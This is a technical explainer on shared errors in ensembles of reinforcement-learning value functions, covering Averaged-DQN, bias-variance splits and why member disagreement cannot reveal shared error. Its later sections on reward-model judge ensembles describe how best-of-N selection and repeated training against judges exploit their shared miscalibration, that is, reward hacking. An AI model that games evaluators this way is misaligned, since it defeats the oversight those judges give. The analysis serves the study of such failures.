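# Detecting shared errors in ensembles of learned value functions

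## Value functions, ensembles and the two parts of their error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Many such programs learn a value function, which predicts how much reward will follow from a situation or choice. A single value function is often noisy, so designers train an ensemble of K functions, called members, and combine their outputs, usually by averaging. Averaging cancels errors that differ between members but keeps errors that all members share. An ensemble can therefore give steady predictions and produce steady behaviour even when every member is wrong in the same direction.

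### Returns, policies and Q-functions

The program, or agent, interacts with its environment in time steps. At each step it receives a state s, which describes the situation, such as the picture on a video game screen or the joint angles of a robot. It then picks an action a, and the environment returns a number, the reward r, and the next state s′. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions.

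Later rewards usually count for less than early ones, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less. The return from a state and action is the first reward that follows, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of 1, 0 and 2 before a game ends, the return is 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62. Chance in the environment or the policy can make the return different each time, so it is useful to predict its average, the expected return.

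A Q-function, written Q(s,a), is a value function that predicts the expected return after the agent takes action a in state s. The true value depends on what the agent does afterwards. *Averaged-DQN* (Anschel, Baram and Shimkin, 2016) uses the standard notation: Q^π is the expected return if the agent follows policy π from then on, and Q* is the expected return if it follows the best possible policy. An agent that knew Q* exactly could act optimally by taking the action with the highest value in every state. A prediction can be right about Q^π and wrong about Q*, so whether a value function is in error depends on which of the two it is compared with.

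One way to learn a Q-function is to wait until the game ends, add up the rewards and move the prediction towards the return. Q-learning, a much-used algorithm from around 1990, does not wait. After each step it builds a target out of the reward it has just received and its own estimate for the next state, and moves the old estimate part of the way towards that target:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α ( r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) )

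The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and the learning rate α sets the size of the update. Building a target from the learner's own estimates is called bootstrapping.

Suppose Q(s,a) is 5, the reward is 1, the highest estimate in the next state is 6, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and the estimate rises from 5 to 5.7. If the next state is actually worth only 4, the correct target would have been 4.6, and the estimate should have fallen to 4.8. The error of 2 in the next state causes an error of 1.8 in the target, and nothing in the update reveals it. In bad cases, the errors compound. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, traces the known examples of runaway estimates to learning from targets built from the learner's own estimates.

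A table of values works only for small problems, so larger ones use a neural network instead. One example is the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari video games from screen images. DQN stores its past experience in a replay buffer and trains on samples from it. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, treat methods of this type as a series of ordinary fitting problems. The learner freezes a copy of the network, uses it to compute targets, fits the network to those targets, and repeats the process with a new copy. Errors can enter at several points. The network may be too small to represent its targets, or training may stop before it has fitted them (approximation error). The stored experience is a finite sample. Learning is also non-stationary, because the targets change with every new copy and the data change with the policy.

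### Why people average value functions

Steadier learning is the most visible benefit. Anschel and colleagues compared DQN with a version that averages the last K snapshots of a single network, running each setting seven times on three Atari games. In Breakout, averaging five snapshots raised the mean score from 245.1 to 381.5 and cut the standard deviation across runs from 124.5 to 20.2. In Asterix, the mean rose from 195.6 to 6,960.0. The standard deviation also rose, from 80.4 to 999.2, but it fell from about 41% of the mean to about 14%.

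Averaging also reduces overestimation, the upward error that arises when the highest of several noisy estimates is used as the value. If three actions are each worth 10 and their estimates are 9, 10 and 11, the estimates are right on average, but the maximum in the update rule selects 11. Thrun and Schwartz calculated the size of this effect in 1993 for errors distributed uniformly between −ε and ε. As Anschel and colleagues restate the result, when n actions are equally good, the target is too high by γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. For four actions, ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.54. Averaging several estimates before taking the maximum reduces the noise and therefore the overestimation, and in all three Atari games the value estimates fell as K increased.

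Some methods use the lowest of the members' estimates in the target, which can make the error negative. *Adaptive Ensemble Q-learning* (2023) gives bounds on the resulting bias for problems small enough to store the values in a table. The lowest estimate is still too high when the approximation error is large and the ensemble is small, and it is too low in the opposite case.

The third use of an ensemble is to estimate uncertainty. If the members' outputs spread widely around their average, the data presumably do not determine the answer. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) describes this spread, called disagreement, as the standard uncertainty signal for learned models of an environment, but in its own experiments disagreement tracked error only near the training data. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead estimates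 uncertainty by training extra value functions to predict randomly generated functions, with rewards constructed to match. The correct outputs are known, so the error can be measured, and the agent receives a bonus for going where that error is large.

Claims of stability are common in this literature. For example, the full title of *RE-SAC* (2026), which applies an ensemble to the control of bus fleets, includes the words "stable and robust". Stability usually means either low variability over time within a training run or similar results across separate runs. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) reserves "stability" for the first and calls the second "reproducibility". It measures both with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, computed from scores. Neither measure compares predicted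 values with returns. An agent can score well in every run even if its values are badly wrong, as long as the best action still has the highest value.

### Splitting the error into b, c and u

The error of member k at a given state and action is its prediction minus the true value. It splits into three terms:

error of member k = b + c + u_k

To define the terms b, c and u_k, imagine repeating the whole of training many times, with fresh data and fresh random starting weights each time. The bias of the training procedure, b, is the average prediction over all these repetitions minus the true value. Now imagine training a great many members on one fixed data set, so that they differ only in their starting weights and other private randomness. The error due to the shared data, c, is the average prediction of these members minus the average over all data sets. The member-specific error, u_k,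 is the prediction of member k minus the average prediction of all members trained on the same data. All three terms vary with the state and action.

This split follows work on supervised learning, where a model fits fixed examples. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) isolates the effect of the training sample by using a hypothetical ensemble of infinitely many predictors with different random starts, as in the definition of c above. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) also uses the term "infinitely ensembled" for such predictors. Adlam and Pennington (2020) give the most exact account in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*. They divide the variance of a model's predictions into a part V_P due to the starting parameters, a part V_D due to the data, and a part V_PD due to the two in combination.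 Averaging over k_P random starts and k_D independent data sets reduces V_P to V_P/k_P, V_D to V_D/k_D and V_PD to V_PD/(k_P k_D), but leaves the bias unchanged.

In an ordinary ensemble k_D is 1, because every member is trained on the same data. Adding members reduces V_P and V_PD, which together make up the variance of u_k, but does not change V_D, the variance of c. In *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (2020), averaging ten networks trained on one data set suppressed the sharp peak in the variance due to initialisation.

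Adlam and Pennington proved their result for a simple kind of regression, and reinforcement learning differs from that setting in two ways. The agent gathers its own data, so "fresh data" has to mean running the whole collection again. The targets also come from earlier estimates, and when the members share targets, it is convenient to count them as part of the shared data. The three terms are still well defined, but when the members' average is used to compute the targets, changing K also changes the training and therefore the size of the terms.

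Averaging the predictions of K members therefore gives an error equal to the shared error b + c, which is the same in every member, plus the average of the u_k. Once the shared data are fixed, the u_k come only from each member's private randomness, so they are independent and the variance of their average is 1/K of a single member's. Their average therefore tends to zero as K grows. Any correlation between the members' total errors comes from the shared error. If each member learned from data gathered independently, c would differ between members and averaging could shrink it as well. Only a change in the training procedure can reduce b, because neither adding members nor giving them independent data affects it.

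Averaging the predictions of trained members does not change b, but averaging inside the targets during training changes the training procedure and so can change b. Anschel and colleagues obtained lower value estimates by using averages in the targets. Such a drop in overestimation is therefore not evidence that averaging predictions after training removes bias.

If five members predict 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 for an action whose true value is 6, their average is 10.0 and their standard deviation is about 0.14. The member-specific errors range from roughly −0.2 to +0.2 and cancel in the average, while the shared error is about +4. Adding a hundred members trained in the same way would leave the average close to 10. Separating the shared error into b and c would require members trained on other data.

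Whether the error changes behaviour depends on the other actions. If every action in that state were overvalued by 4, their ranking would stay the same and the agent would still choose correctly. If instead a second action is worth 7 and all five members value it correctly, each member prefers the worse action by about 3, and a vote among them would be unanimous. The agent then loses 1 unit of expected return each time it chooses that action.

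Comparing independent training runs can reveal a little more of the error than comparing members of one ensemble. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likens the differences between runs to nature and nurture, because agents produced by one algorithm start out different and then have different experiences. Since each run gathers its own data, differences between the runs' predictions can reveal c as well as u_k. The bias b is the same in every run, so the runs can agree perfectly even when b is large.

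### Where shared error comes from

Members usually train on the same data, so if a replay buffer holds mostly lucky outcomes for some action, all of them will overvalue it. They usually have the same architecture, so if one network is too small to distinguish two situations, the others will be too. They often share targets as well. In the Ensemble-DQN algorithm that Anschel and colleagues describe, K networks all fit one target computed from their average, so an error in that target passes to each of them. If the environment changes after the agent has gathered its data, the old data will cause errors in every member.

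Similar questions arise for reward models, which are learned functions that score an output, such as a chatbot's answer, by how much people would prefer it. A value function instead predicts the rewards still to come after a state and action, and usually learns partly from its own estimates. The same arithmetic applies to both because each ensemble member estimates a number that has a true value, and averaging the members averages their errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write the error of judge j as c + u_j, where a judge is a reward model or a language model that grades answers. Their c is all the error the judges have in common, so it corresponds to b + c here, and averaging does not reduce it. The sources of shared error are also much the same, namely related data, related architectures and related preference signals. Reward models do not bootstrap,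 so human preference labels take the place of the common target, and a quirk in the labels affects every model trained on them.

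## What averaging removes and what it leaves

Researchers can rarely observe b, c and u_k separately. Most analyses of ensembles instead use the variance of one member's error and the correlation between two members' errors. Together these determine how much random error averaging can remove. Neither includes the bias, so the bias needs a separate term.

### The variance of an average

Suppose each of the K members has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The covariance of the two errors is then ρσ². The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the sum of all the covariances. There are K variances and K(K − 1) ordered pairs of different members, so the summed errors have variance Kσ² + K(K − 1)ρσ². The average is the sum divided by K, which divides the variance by K²:

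variance of the average = σ² ( 1/K + (K − 1)ρ/K )

If ρ is 0, this is σ²/K, so ten members cut the standard deviation to about a third. If ρ is 1, it is σ² for every K. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Ensembles* (Lindenberg, Nordqvist and Lindahl, 2020) uses the formula to explain why averaged Q-values can be better than individual ones, and notes that averaging gives no benefit when the errors are perfectly correlated. For values of ρ in between, the first term vanishes as K grows and the second tends to ρσ², so adding members cannot bring the variance below ρσ².

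The effective ensemble size, K_eff, expresses the same fact as a number of members. It is the number of members with independent errors whose average would have the same variance. Setting σ²/K_eff equal to the variance above gives

K_eff = K / ( 1 + (K − 1)ρ )

which approaches 1/ρ as K grows. Afrin and Shihab relate the formula to the design effect that Leslie Kish described in 1965 for surveys whose respondents resemble one another. Modest correlations already have a large effect:

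| Correlation ρ | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

If the variances are equal, the formula is exact even when the correlation differs between pairs, with ρ as the average over pairs. *Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026) applies the formula to models that outline structures in medical images, where the quantity averaged is whether each model fails on an image. Pools of four deliberately diverse models had effective sizes between 1.56 and 2.92, depending on the task. With a different threshold for failure, the range was 1.87 to 3.00.

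If the whole of training is repeated many times with fresh data, two members of one ensemble share c but differ in u_k, so the covariance of their errors is the variance of c. Dividing this by the variance of c + u_k gives ρ. The bias b is the same in every repetition, so it affects neither σ² nor ρ. An ensemble can therefore have almost uncorrelated errors and a large effective size even when b gives its members a large shared error.

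In practice, people estimate ρ across many cases, such as images or states, because repeating the training takes a lot of compute. This estimate includes part of the bias. If all members do badly on the same difficult cases, their errors rise and fall together, which raises ρ. A bias that is the same in every case still has no effect, because adding a constant to the errors doesn't change their correlation.

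Theoretical work often sets ρ to zero. *BCPPO* (2026), a method for reinforcement learning under safety constraints, does so in one of its proofs but calls the assumption an idealisation, since its value functions share experience and targets. Other methods are designed to reduce ρ. For example, *Reducing Variance in Temporal-Difference Value Estimation via Ensemble of Deep Networks* (2022) introduces MeanQ, which keeps members as uncorrelated as possible.

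### Adding the bias

Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, derived an expression for the error of an averaged prediction that includes bias, variance, covariance and noise. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, give it in the form that later papers usually quote, without the noise term:

expected squared error = (average bias)² + (1/K) × average variance + (1 − 1/K) × average covariance

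With equal variances and equal correlations, the last two terms are the variance formula above. The first term does not contain K. Brown and colleagues note that an equivalent formula appeared in Harry Markowitz's 1952 work on investment portfolios. Holding shares in many companies protects an investor against one company's troubles, but not against a fall in the whole market.

The noise term matters when predictions are compared with noisy measurements. A single measured return varies randomly around the expected return, so comparing predictions with single returns adds a constant to the squared error, however good the predictions are.

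The bias term is the square of the average bias, which *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) says should be called the bias of the ensemble. If an ensemble has two members with biases of +2 and −2, its bias is zero. Members trained by the same procedure have the same bias, so nothing cancels. Members with different architectures or learning rules can have biases of opposite sign, and averaging then removes some of the error each would make alone.

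The effect of the shared data, c, contributes to the covariance between members if the expectation is taken over repetitions with fresh data, because c then varies. If the data are fixed, c is a constant and is part of the bias, and the covariance between members is zero. Averaging the members leaves c in place either way. *Bias, Variance and the Combination of Least Squares Estimators* shows that, in the first case, giving the members independent data sets makes the covariance term zero.

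In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), Fortuna and Bertalanič measured how much error can remain after averaging when the members are independent apart from a shared bias. They asked language models for rough numerical estimates, such as quantities in geography or physics, and averaged up to 30 independent answers from the same model. They measured errors in powers of ten and capped them at three. The mean error was 1.84 for one answer, 1.73 for five and 1.71 for thirty. Biases on individual questions accounted for about 87% of the squared error, so averaging could remove at most 13% of it. This would reduce the root-mean-square error by at most about 7%, close to the reduction they observed.

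Some of the reference answers in that study were implausible, and a wrong reference answer makes every member appear to share an error. A team of five different models did better than any of its members, as the formula predicts if their biases partly cancel. The same arithmetic applies to Q-learning, but the 87% figure does not carry over, because the study's models were not value functions and did not bootstrap.

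Since the covariance matters, Brown and colleagues question training the members separately. They analyse negative correlation learning, which adds a term to each member's training error that rewards departures from the average. When the term's coefficient is 0, the members learn separately, and when it is 1, they learn as a single large model whose output is the average. Negative correlations can make the variance of the average fall faster than 1/K. At the lowest possible correlation, −1/(K − 1), the varying parts of the errors cancel completely.

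However, the method assumes that the training examples contain the correct answers. A Q-learner would have to use its bootstrapped target instead. Joint training would then bring the average closer to that target, including any error in it.

### Averaged-DQN

The founding demonstration of stability through averaging in deep Q-learning is the Averaged-DQN algorithm of Anschel and colleagues. Where DQN computes its targets from one frozen copy of the network, Averaged-DQN keeps the last K copies and works as follows:

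1. For each next state in the replay buffer, average the K copies' predictions for every action.
2. Take the highest average, multiply it by γ and add the observed reward to get the target.
3. Fit one new network to the targets, store it, and drop the oldest copy.
4. Let the agent gather more experience, and repeat.

The final value function is the average of the last K copies of the network. Training requires K times as many predictions, but only one network learns, so the part that takes the most computation does not grow. The copies come from different points in training, so their average can lag when the correct values change.

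To explain why this should help, the paper splits the error of a DQN prediction into three parts. The target approximation error is the prediction minus the target the network was trained to match. The overestimation error is that target minus a cleaner target, the one the learner would have computed if the previous network had matched its own targets exactly. The optimality difference is the cleaner target minus the true optimal value, and it corresponds to the error of ordinary tabular Q-learning. For example, with a prediction of 12, a target of 11, a cleaner target of 10.5 and a true optimal value of 10, the three parts are 1, 0.5 and 0.5.

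The target approximation error can change behaviour even when the target is exactly right, because it can raise the estimated value of a worse action above that of the best one. DQN's score in Breakout sometimes drops suddenly and usually recovers by the next evaluation. Anschel and colleagues hypothesise that these drops occur when approximation errors push the agent away from a good policy.

Their mathematical model is a chain of M states. The agent starts at one end, moves one state along at each step and stops at the other end. All rewards are zero, so every true value is zero and anything the network predicts is error. Each fit adds a fresh approximation error with variance σ² at each state. Bootstrapping passes the errors back along the chain, multiplied by γ at each step, so a single DQN has this variance at the start:

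σ² ( 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … + γ^(2(M−1)) )

*Averaged-DQN: Variance Reduction and Stabilization for Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares two ways of reducing the variance of DQN's value estimates. In Ensemble-DQN, whose K networks learn in parallel from a shared target, the variance falls to 1/K of DQN's. In Averaged-DQN it falls further, because an error at the start state passes through one average, but an error from further along the chain of states passes through several on its way back. For K = 10, the paper's formula multiplies the variance due to the start state by 0.1 and the variance due to the next state by 0.067.

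The full Atari results, measured after 120 million frames, include a third game, Seaquest, and larger values of K. Standard deviations across the seven runs of each setting are in brackets:

| Game | DQN | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 245.1 (124.5) | 381.5 (20.2) | 381.8 (24.2) | not reported |
| Seaquest | 3,775.2 (1,575.6) | 5,740.2 (664.8) | 9,961.7 (1,946.9) | 10,475.1 (2,926.6) |
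| Asterix | 195.6 (80.4) | 6,960.0 (999.2) | 8,008.3 (243.6) | 8,364.9 (618.6) |

The mean score rose with K in all three games, although in Breakout nearly all of the gain came from the first five networks. Variability did not fall as steadily as the paper's summary suggests. In Seaquest, the standard deviation fell from 42% of the mean to 12% with five networks, then rose to 20% with ten and 28% with fifteen. Seven runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the table does not show that more averaging always makes results more consistent.

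The paper interprets the lower value estimates at larger K as a reduction in overestimation, but it has no exact values for the Atari games to compare them with.

A second experiment used a 20 by 20 grid, where the exact values were known. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, can move in four directions and receives a reward of 1 in the top right corner, with γ = 0.9. The replay buffer held every combination of state and action, so missing data could not cause errors. Over 40 runs per setting, averaging more networks eventually reduced the overestimation. In a separate comparison over 20 runs, Ensemble-DQN overestimated the values far more than Averaged-DQN, consistent with the chain model. The Atari experiments left out Ensemble-DQN because it required too much computation.

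### The assumption of zero-mean errors

The chain calculation assumes that approximation errors have mean zero and are uncorrelated across fits and across networks. These assumptions exclude shared error, so the only error left is variance, which averaging can make arbitrarily small.

Anschel and colleagues list causes of the approximation error that fit the assumptions to different degrees. One is that training stops before the network has fully matched its target, and the remaining gap may well vary from one fit to the next. Another is the network's limited representation power, which can cause errors of the same sign in every fit.

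The third cause is the finite replay buffer. With the paper's settings, the errors it causes are unlikely to be independent across frozen copies, because DQN replaces only about 1% of the stored experience between one copy and the next and starts each new fit from the previous network's weights. A misleading sample in the buffer can therefore affect dozens of successive copies in the same way.

Zero-mean errors were a standard assumption before Averaged-DQN and remained common afterwards. *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1993) based its formula for overestimation on independent errors of this kind. It warned that real approximation errors are generally not independent, and that networks of fixed size probably keep some minimum error however many examples they are trained on. *Adaptive Ensemble Q-learning* lets the range of the errors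 differ between members but keeps the errors independent and centred on zero. Some recent work allows for bias. *CARE-VI* (2026) describes the error of a learned value function as a bias from finite data and function approximation plus a random fluctuation from training, and *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) splits the error of an ensemble's average in a similar way.

Limited capacity does not always produce the same error in every ensemble member. Lindenberg and colleagues trained agents with deliberately small networks to land a simulated spacecraft. Choosing actions by the average of five such agents gave better results than the agents achieved alone, and the advantage persisted late in training. They concluded that some agents had settled on different imperfect policies. They measured only performance, so the experiment does not show how much value error the five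 agents still shared.

### The chain with a shared error

Adding a shared error to the chain shows how much depends on the zero-mean assumption. The figures below come from an illustrative calculation, not from the Averaged-DQN paper. The chain has 10 states and γ = 0.9. At each state, each member's approximation error is an independent random part with standard deviation 1 plus a constant 0.3 that all members share.

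The random parts add up as variances, so for one member the variance at the start is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … + 0.81⁹ = 4.62, and the standard deviation is 2.15. The shared parts add up directly, giving 0.3 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹) = 1.95. Parallel members, as in Ensemble-DQN, reduce only the first of these:

| Members | Standard deviation at the start | Bias at the start | Root mean squared error |
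|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 1.95 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 1.95 | 1.97 |

Going from 1 member to 100 cuts the prediction's spread across training runs by a factor of ten, but reduces its total error by only about a third. The true value at the start is 0, yet with 100 members about 95% of training runs would predict a value between 1.5 and 2.4. Someone who looked only at how closely the runs agree would have good reason to trust the prediction. Averaged-DQN would have the same bias, because it replaces each estimate with an average of earlier ones, and averaging doesn't remove a constant error that they all share.

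At each state the shared error is less than a third of the size of the noise, but bootstrapping makes it accumulate faster. In a very long chain, the bias at the start tends to 0.3/(1 − γ), while the standard deviation for one member tends to 1/√(1 − γ²). With γ = 0.9 these are 3.0 and 2.3. With γ = 0.99 they are 30 and 7.1, and averaging ten members would reduce the standard deviation to 2.2 without changing the bias. The calculation assumes that the shared error has the same sign at every state. If its sign varied, part of it would cancel along the chain.

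This kind of bias can also change which action the agent chooses, because it can differ between actions. In the chain, it grows with the number of steps remaining. The bias is 1.95 for a route through ten such states and 0.57 for a route through two. An agent choosing between them will prefer the longer route unless the shorter one's true value is higher by more than 1.38, and the estimated difference between the routes will be nearly the same for every member of a large ensemble.

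### Where averaging does reduce bias

Averaging does not generally reduce bias, but it does reduce overestimation, because variance causes it. For n equally good actions, Thrun and Schwartz give the expected overestimation as γε(n − 1)/(n + 1). The highest of n independent errors spread uniformly between −ε and ε lies on average n/(n + 1) of the way up the range, which is ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) above zero, and discounting multiplies this by γ. The formula is an upper bound because overestimation is smaller when the actions differ in value, and disappears when the best action is so far ahead that no error can make another look better.

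For 4 actions, ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.99 × 3/5 = 0.594. If an ensemble averages ten members' estimates of each action before taking the maximum, and the members' errors are independent, the standard deviation of each action's error falls from 0.58 to 0.18. The averaged errors are close to normally distributed, and the highest of four normal errors is on average about 1.03 standard deviations above zero, so the overestimation falls to about 0.19. If the members' errors are identical, averaging changes nothing and the overestimation is still 0.594. If the correlation between members' errors is 0.5, the overestimation is about 0.44.

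When all ten members make identical errors, those errors still differ between actions. The maximum then selects the action that the members overvalue most, and that error enters the target. An error that is also the same for every action would not affect which action the maximum selects, but it would still enter the target at its full size multiplied by γ.

The reduction can determine whether learning works at all. Thrun and Schwartz considered tasks with a single reward of 1 at a goal. For the agent to find its way, states closer to the goal must have higher values. Discounting makes the true values fall with distance from the goal, but overestimation adds to the estimates at every step. If γ is close to 1, the added amount can exceed the fall and put the values in the wrong order. In their worst case, Q-learning should fail when γ is greater than 1/(1 + c), where c is the average of the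 highest error, ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

With 5 actions and ε = 0.1, that limit on γ is 0.9375. Extending the paper's calculation to the average of ten members raises the limit to about 0.98 if their errors are independent, but leaves it at 0.9375 if their errors are identical. In the paper's simulated robot task, one learner failed completely at γ = 0.98 and above. With another kind of network, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no state could be worth more than 1.

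These reductions require averaging inside the target, before taking the maximum, and a finite ensemble still removes only part of the bias. *Adaptive Ensemble Q-learning* notes that the average of positive biases is still positive, which is one reason later methods use the lowest of several estimates instead. The variance formula for averages does not apply to those methods, because the minimum is not a linear combination of the members' outputs.

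## What disagreement between members can and cannot show

An exact formula relates the disagreement between an ensemble's members to error, but it also contains a quantity that the members' outputs do not determine. Disagreement alone therefore cannot measure error, though it is an appealing substitute because users can observe it but usually cannot observe the true values.

### The ambiguity decomposition

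Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, measured disagreement at an input as the average squared distance between the members' outputs and their mean. They called this quantity the ambiguity and derived the following identity:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − disagreement

Each member's error is its difference from the ensemble average plus the average's own error. Squaring that sum gives two squares and a cross term. The differences add up to zero across members, so the cross terms do too, and rearranging the remaining terms gives the identity. It holds exactly at every input and for any number of members.

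The members of the earlier ensemble predict 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 when the true value is 6. Their average squared error is 16.02 and their disagreement is 0.02, so the squared error of their average prediction is 16.00. If the true value were 10, their disagreement would still be 0.02, but their average squared error would also be 0.02, and the squared error of their average prediction would be 0. Disagreement therefore can't distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them requires the members' average squared error, which can't be calculated without the true value.

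Krogh and Vedelsby estimated the members' average error from held-out examples. They trained five networks to reproduce a square wave from 200 examples and held back a different 40 for each network. The held-out error minus the disagreement came close to the ensemble's true error. This works because the held-out examples contain correct answers. A Q-learner's stored experience contains rewards and next states, not correct values, so the same procedure with bootstrapped targets would measure how far the members are from their targets but would not detect errors in the targets.

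The members' average squared error is at least as large as their disagreement, because the squared error of their mean cannot be negative. Strong disagreement therefore proves that the members are inaccurate on average, although their mean may still be right, as when two members predict 0 and 20 and the true value is 10. Weak disagreement does not show whether the members are accurate. Krogh and Vedelsby noted that strongly biased networks learn very similar functions and so agree even on inputs outside the training set.

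### Why the outputs cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab, whose split of a judge's error into c and u_j appeared earlier, proved this observation. Each of their judges scores candidate answers to a prompt, and each score is the sum of the candidate's true quality, an offset that the judge applies to every answer to that prompt, and an error that varies between candidates. They take variances and correlations over candidates for one prompt, not over repeated training runs.

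If all K judges have the same offset and the same error variance σ², and their errors have average correlation ρ, then

expected disagreement = σ² (1 − 1/K)(1 − ρ)

Adding the variance of the averaged error, from the formula in the previous section, gives exactly σ². A single judge's variance therefore divides into a part that survives averaging and a part that appears as disagreement. For example, if two judges have errors of 3 and 1, their average is wrong by 2 and they lie 1 above and 1 below it. Disagreement depends only on those distances of 1. With five judges and σ² = 1, the division is as follows:

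| Correlation ρ | Variance of the averaged error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The ensemble that agrees more is worse, but this ordering depends on σ² being the same in each row, and in practice σ² is unknown. Five judges with uncorrelated errors of variance 0.1 would also have an expected disagreement of 0.08, but the variance of their averaged error would be only 0.02. Ensembles with the same expected disagreement can therefore have averaged errors whose variances differ by a factor of 46. Disagreement can also arise because judges differ in offset or scale, which is why Afrin and Shihab require calibrated scores.

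To prove that no other calculation on the scores can do better, they pick any function h of the candidates that averages to zero. They then compare two possible situations:

1. In the first, a candidate's true quality is q and a judge's error is e, so the score is q + e, leaving out the offset.
2. In the second, the true quality is q + h and every judge's error is e − h. The score is (q + h) + (e − h), which is again q + e.

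Every score is the same in both situations. Disagreement is the same too, because subtracting h from all the errors leaves the distances between them unchanged. The error of the average, however, changes by −h. Since h can be as large as one likes, the scores are compatible with any amount of shared error. A small example with three judges, where h is −2 for candidate A and +2 for candidate B, shows what is at stake:

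| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 7, 8, 9 | 7, 6, 5 |
| Average score | 8 | 6 |
| Disagreement | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| True quality, first situation | 8 | 6 |
| Errors, first situation | −1, 0, +1 | +1, 0, −1 |
| True quality, second situation | 6 | 8 |
| Errors, second situation | +1, +2, +3 | −1, −2, −3 |

Choosing A is right in the first situation and wrong in the second. The result applies to every statistic computed from the scores alone, including votes, correlations between the judges' scores, and the output of a trained error detector whose only input is those scores.

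Afrin and Shihab leave open two ways around the limit. The first is to assume something about the structure of the errors. They cite CARE, a 2026 method by Zhao and colleagues that recovers shared influences from scores alone if its model of how those influences act is correct. The second is to use an anchor, a measure of the true quantity from outside the ensemble.

The proof also applies to value functions if states and actions replace candidates. However, a Q-learner has recorded rewards from the environment in addition to its members' outputs, and these rewards restrict what the true values can be. The proof therefore does not cover a test that compares predictions with those rewards. For actions missing from the data, the rewards do not restrict h in this way.

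### Choosing the best of N candidates

Shared error does more damage when a system selects for high scores. Afrin and Shihab analyse a generator that draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest average score. They call the amount by which that score exceeds the candidate's true quality the overstatement. Their main assumption is that the errors are sub-Gaussian, which means that extreme errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with a stated variance. If v is that variance for the averaged error, then

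expected overstatement ≤ average offset + √(2v ln N)

The overstatement can't exceed the offset plus the largest of the N errors, so the proof bounds the largest error. For any positive λ, the exponential of λ times the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials of λ times each of the N errors. The tail assumption limits the mean of each exponential to exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms bounds the expected largest error by (ln N)/λ + λv/2, and choosing λ to minimize this bound gives √(2v ln N).

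The bound grows slowly with N, rising by 41% when the number of candidates goes from 32 to 1,024. It depends more heavily on correlation. With the five judges above, N = 32 and no offset, the bound is 1.18 at ρ = 0, 2.04 at ρ = 0.5 and 2.53 at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 0.9, adding an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would reduce it only to 2.50.

A second bound limits the quality lost by choosing the wrong candidate. The chosen candidate scores at least as high as the best one, so its error must exceed the best one's error by at least the quality lost. The expected loss is therefore at most 2√(2v ln N). The offset cancels because it raises all the candidates' scores equally. The maximum in a Q-learning target selects among actions in the same way, but the overstatement then enters the next round of learning.

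Both bounds require the errors to average zero over the candidates that the search produces. They cover a search that reacts to earlier scores only if the errors still average zero given everything observed so far. Repeated training against the judges can break this condition by moving the generator towards answers on which the judges are badly calibrated, so the bounds do not cover such training.

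Afrin and Shihab checked the bounds in simulations with normally distributed errors. They simulated 50,000 prompts for each of 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and N. Average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and average quality loss never exceeded 12% of its bound. The bounds are therefore loose even when the assumptions hold exactly, and the simulations cannot show whether real judges satisfy those assumptions.

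### Anchors with errors of their own

An anchor can also be wrong. If it rates a candidate 2 points too high, every judge will appear to have rated that candidate 2 points too low. Anchor noise that has variance τ² and is independent of the judges' errors adds τ² to the apparent variance of the averaged error but leaves disagreement unchanged, so it looks the same as an error that all the judges share.

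Comparing the judges with an anchor does not reveal errors they share. For example, if the judges overrate long answers and the anchor overrates them by the same amount, the comparison will show no error.

To remove independent noise, Afrin and Shihab use two anchors. They measure the judges' errors against each anchor and take the covariance between the two sets of measurements. Each set contains the judges' true errors plus the noise of one anchor. If the two noises are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, they contribute nothing to the covariance, which leaves only the variance of the true errors. In a simulation with four judges and a correlation of 0.5, the true variance of the averaged error was 0.625:

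| Variance of anchor noise | Estimate from one anchor | Estimate from two anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| 0.25 | 0.871 | 0.622 |
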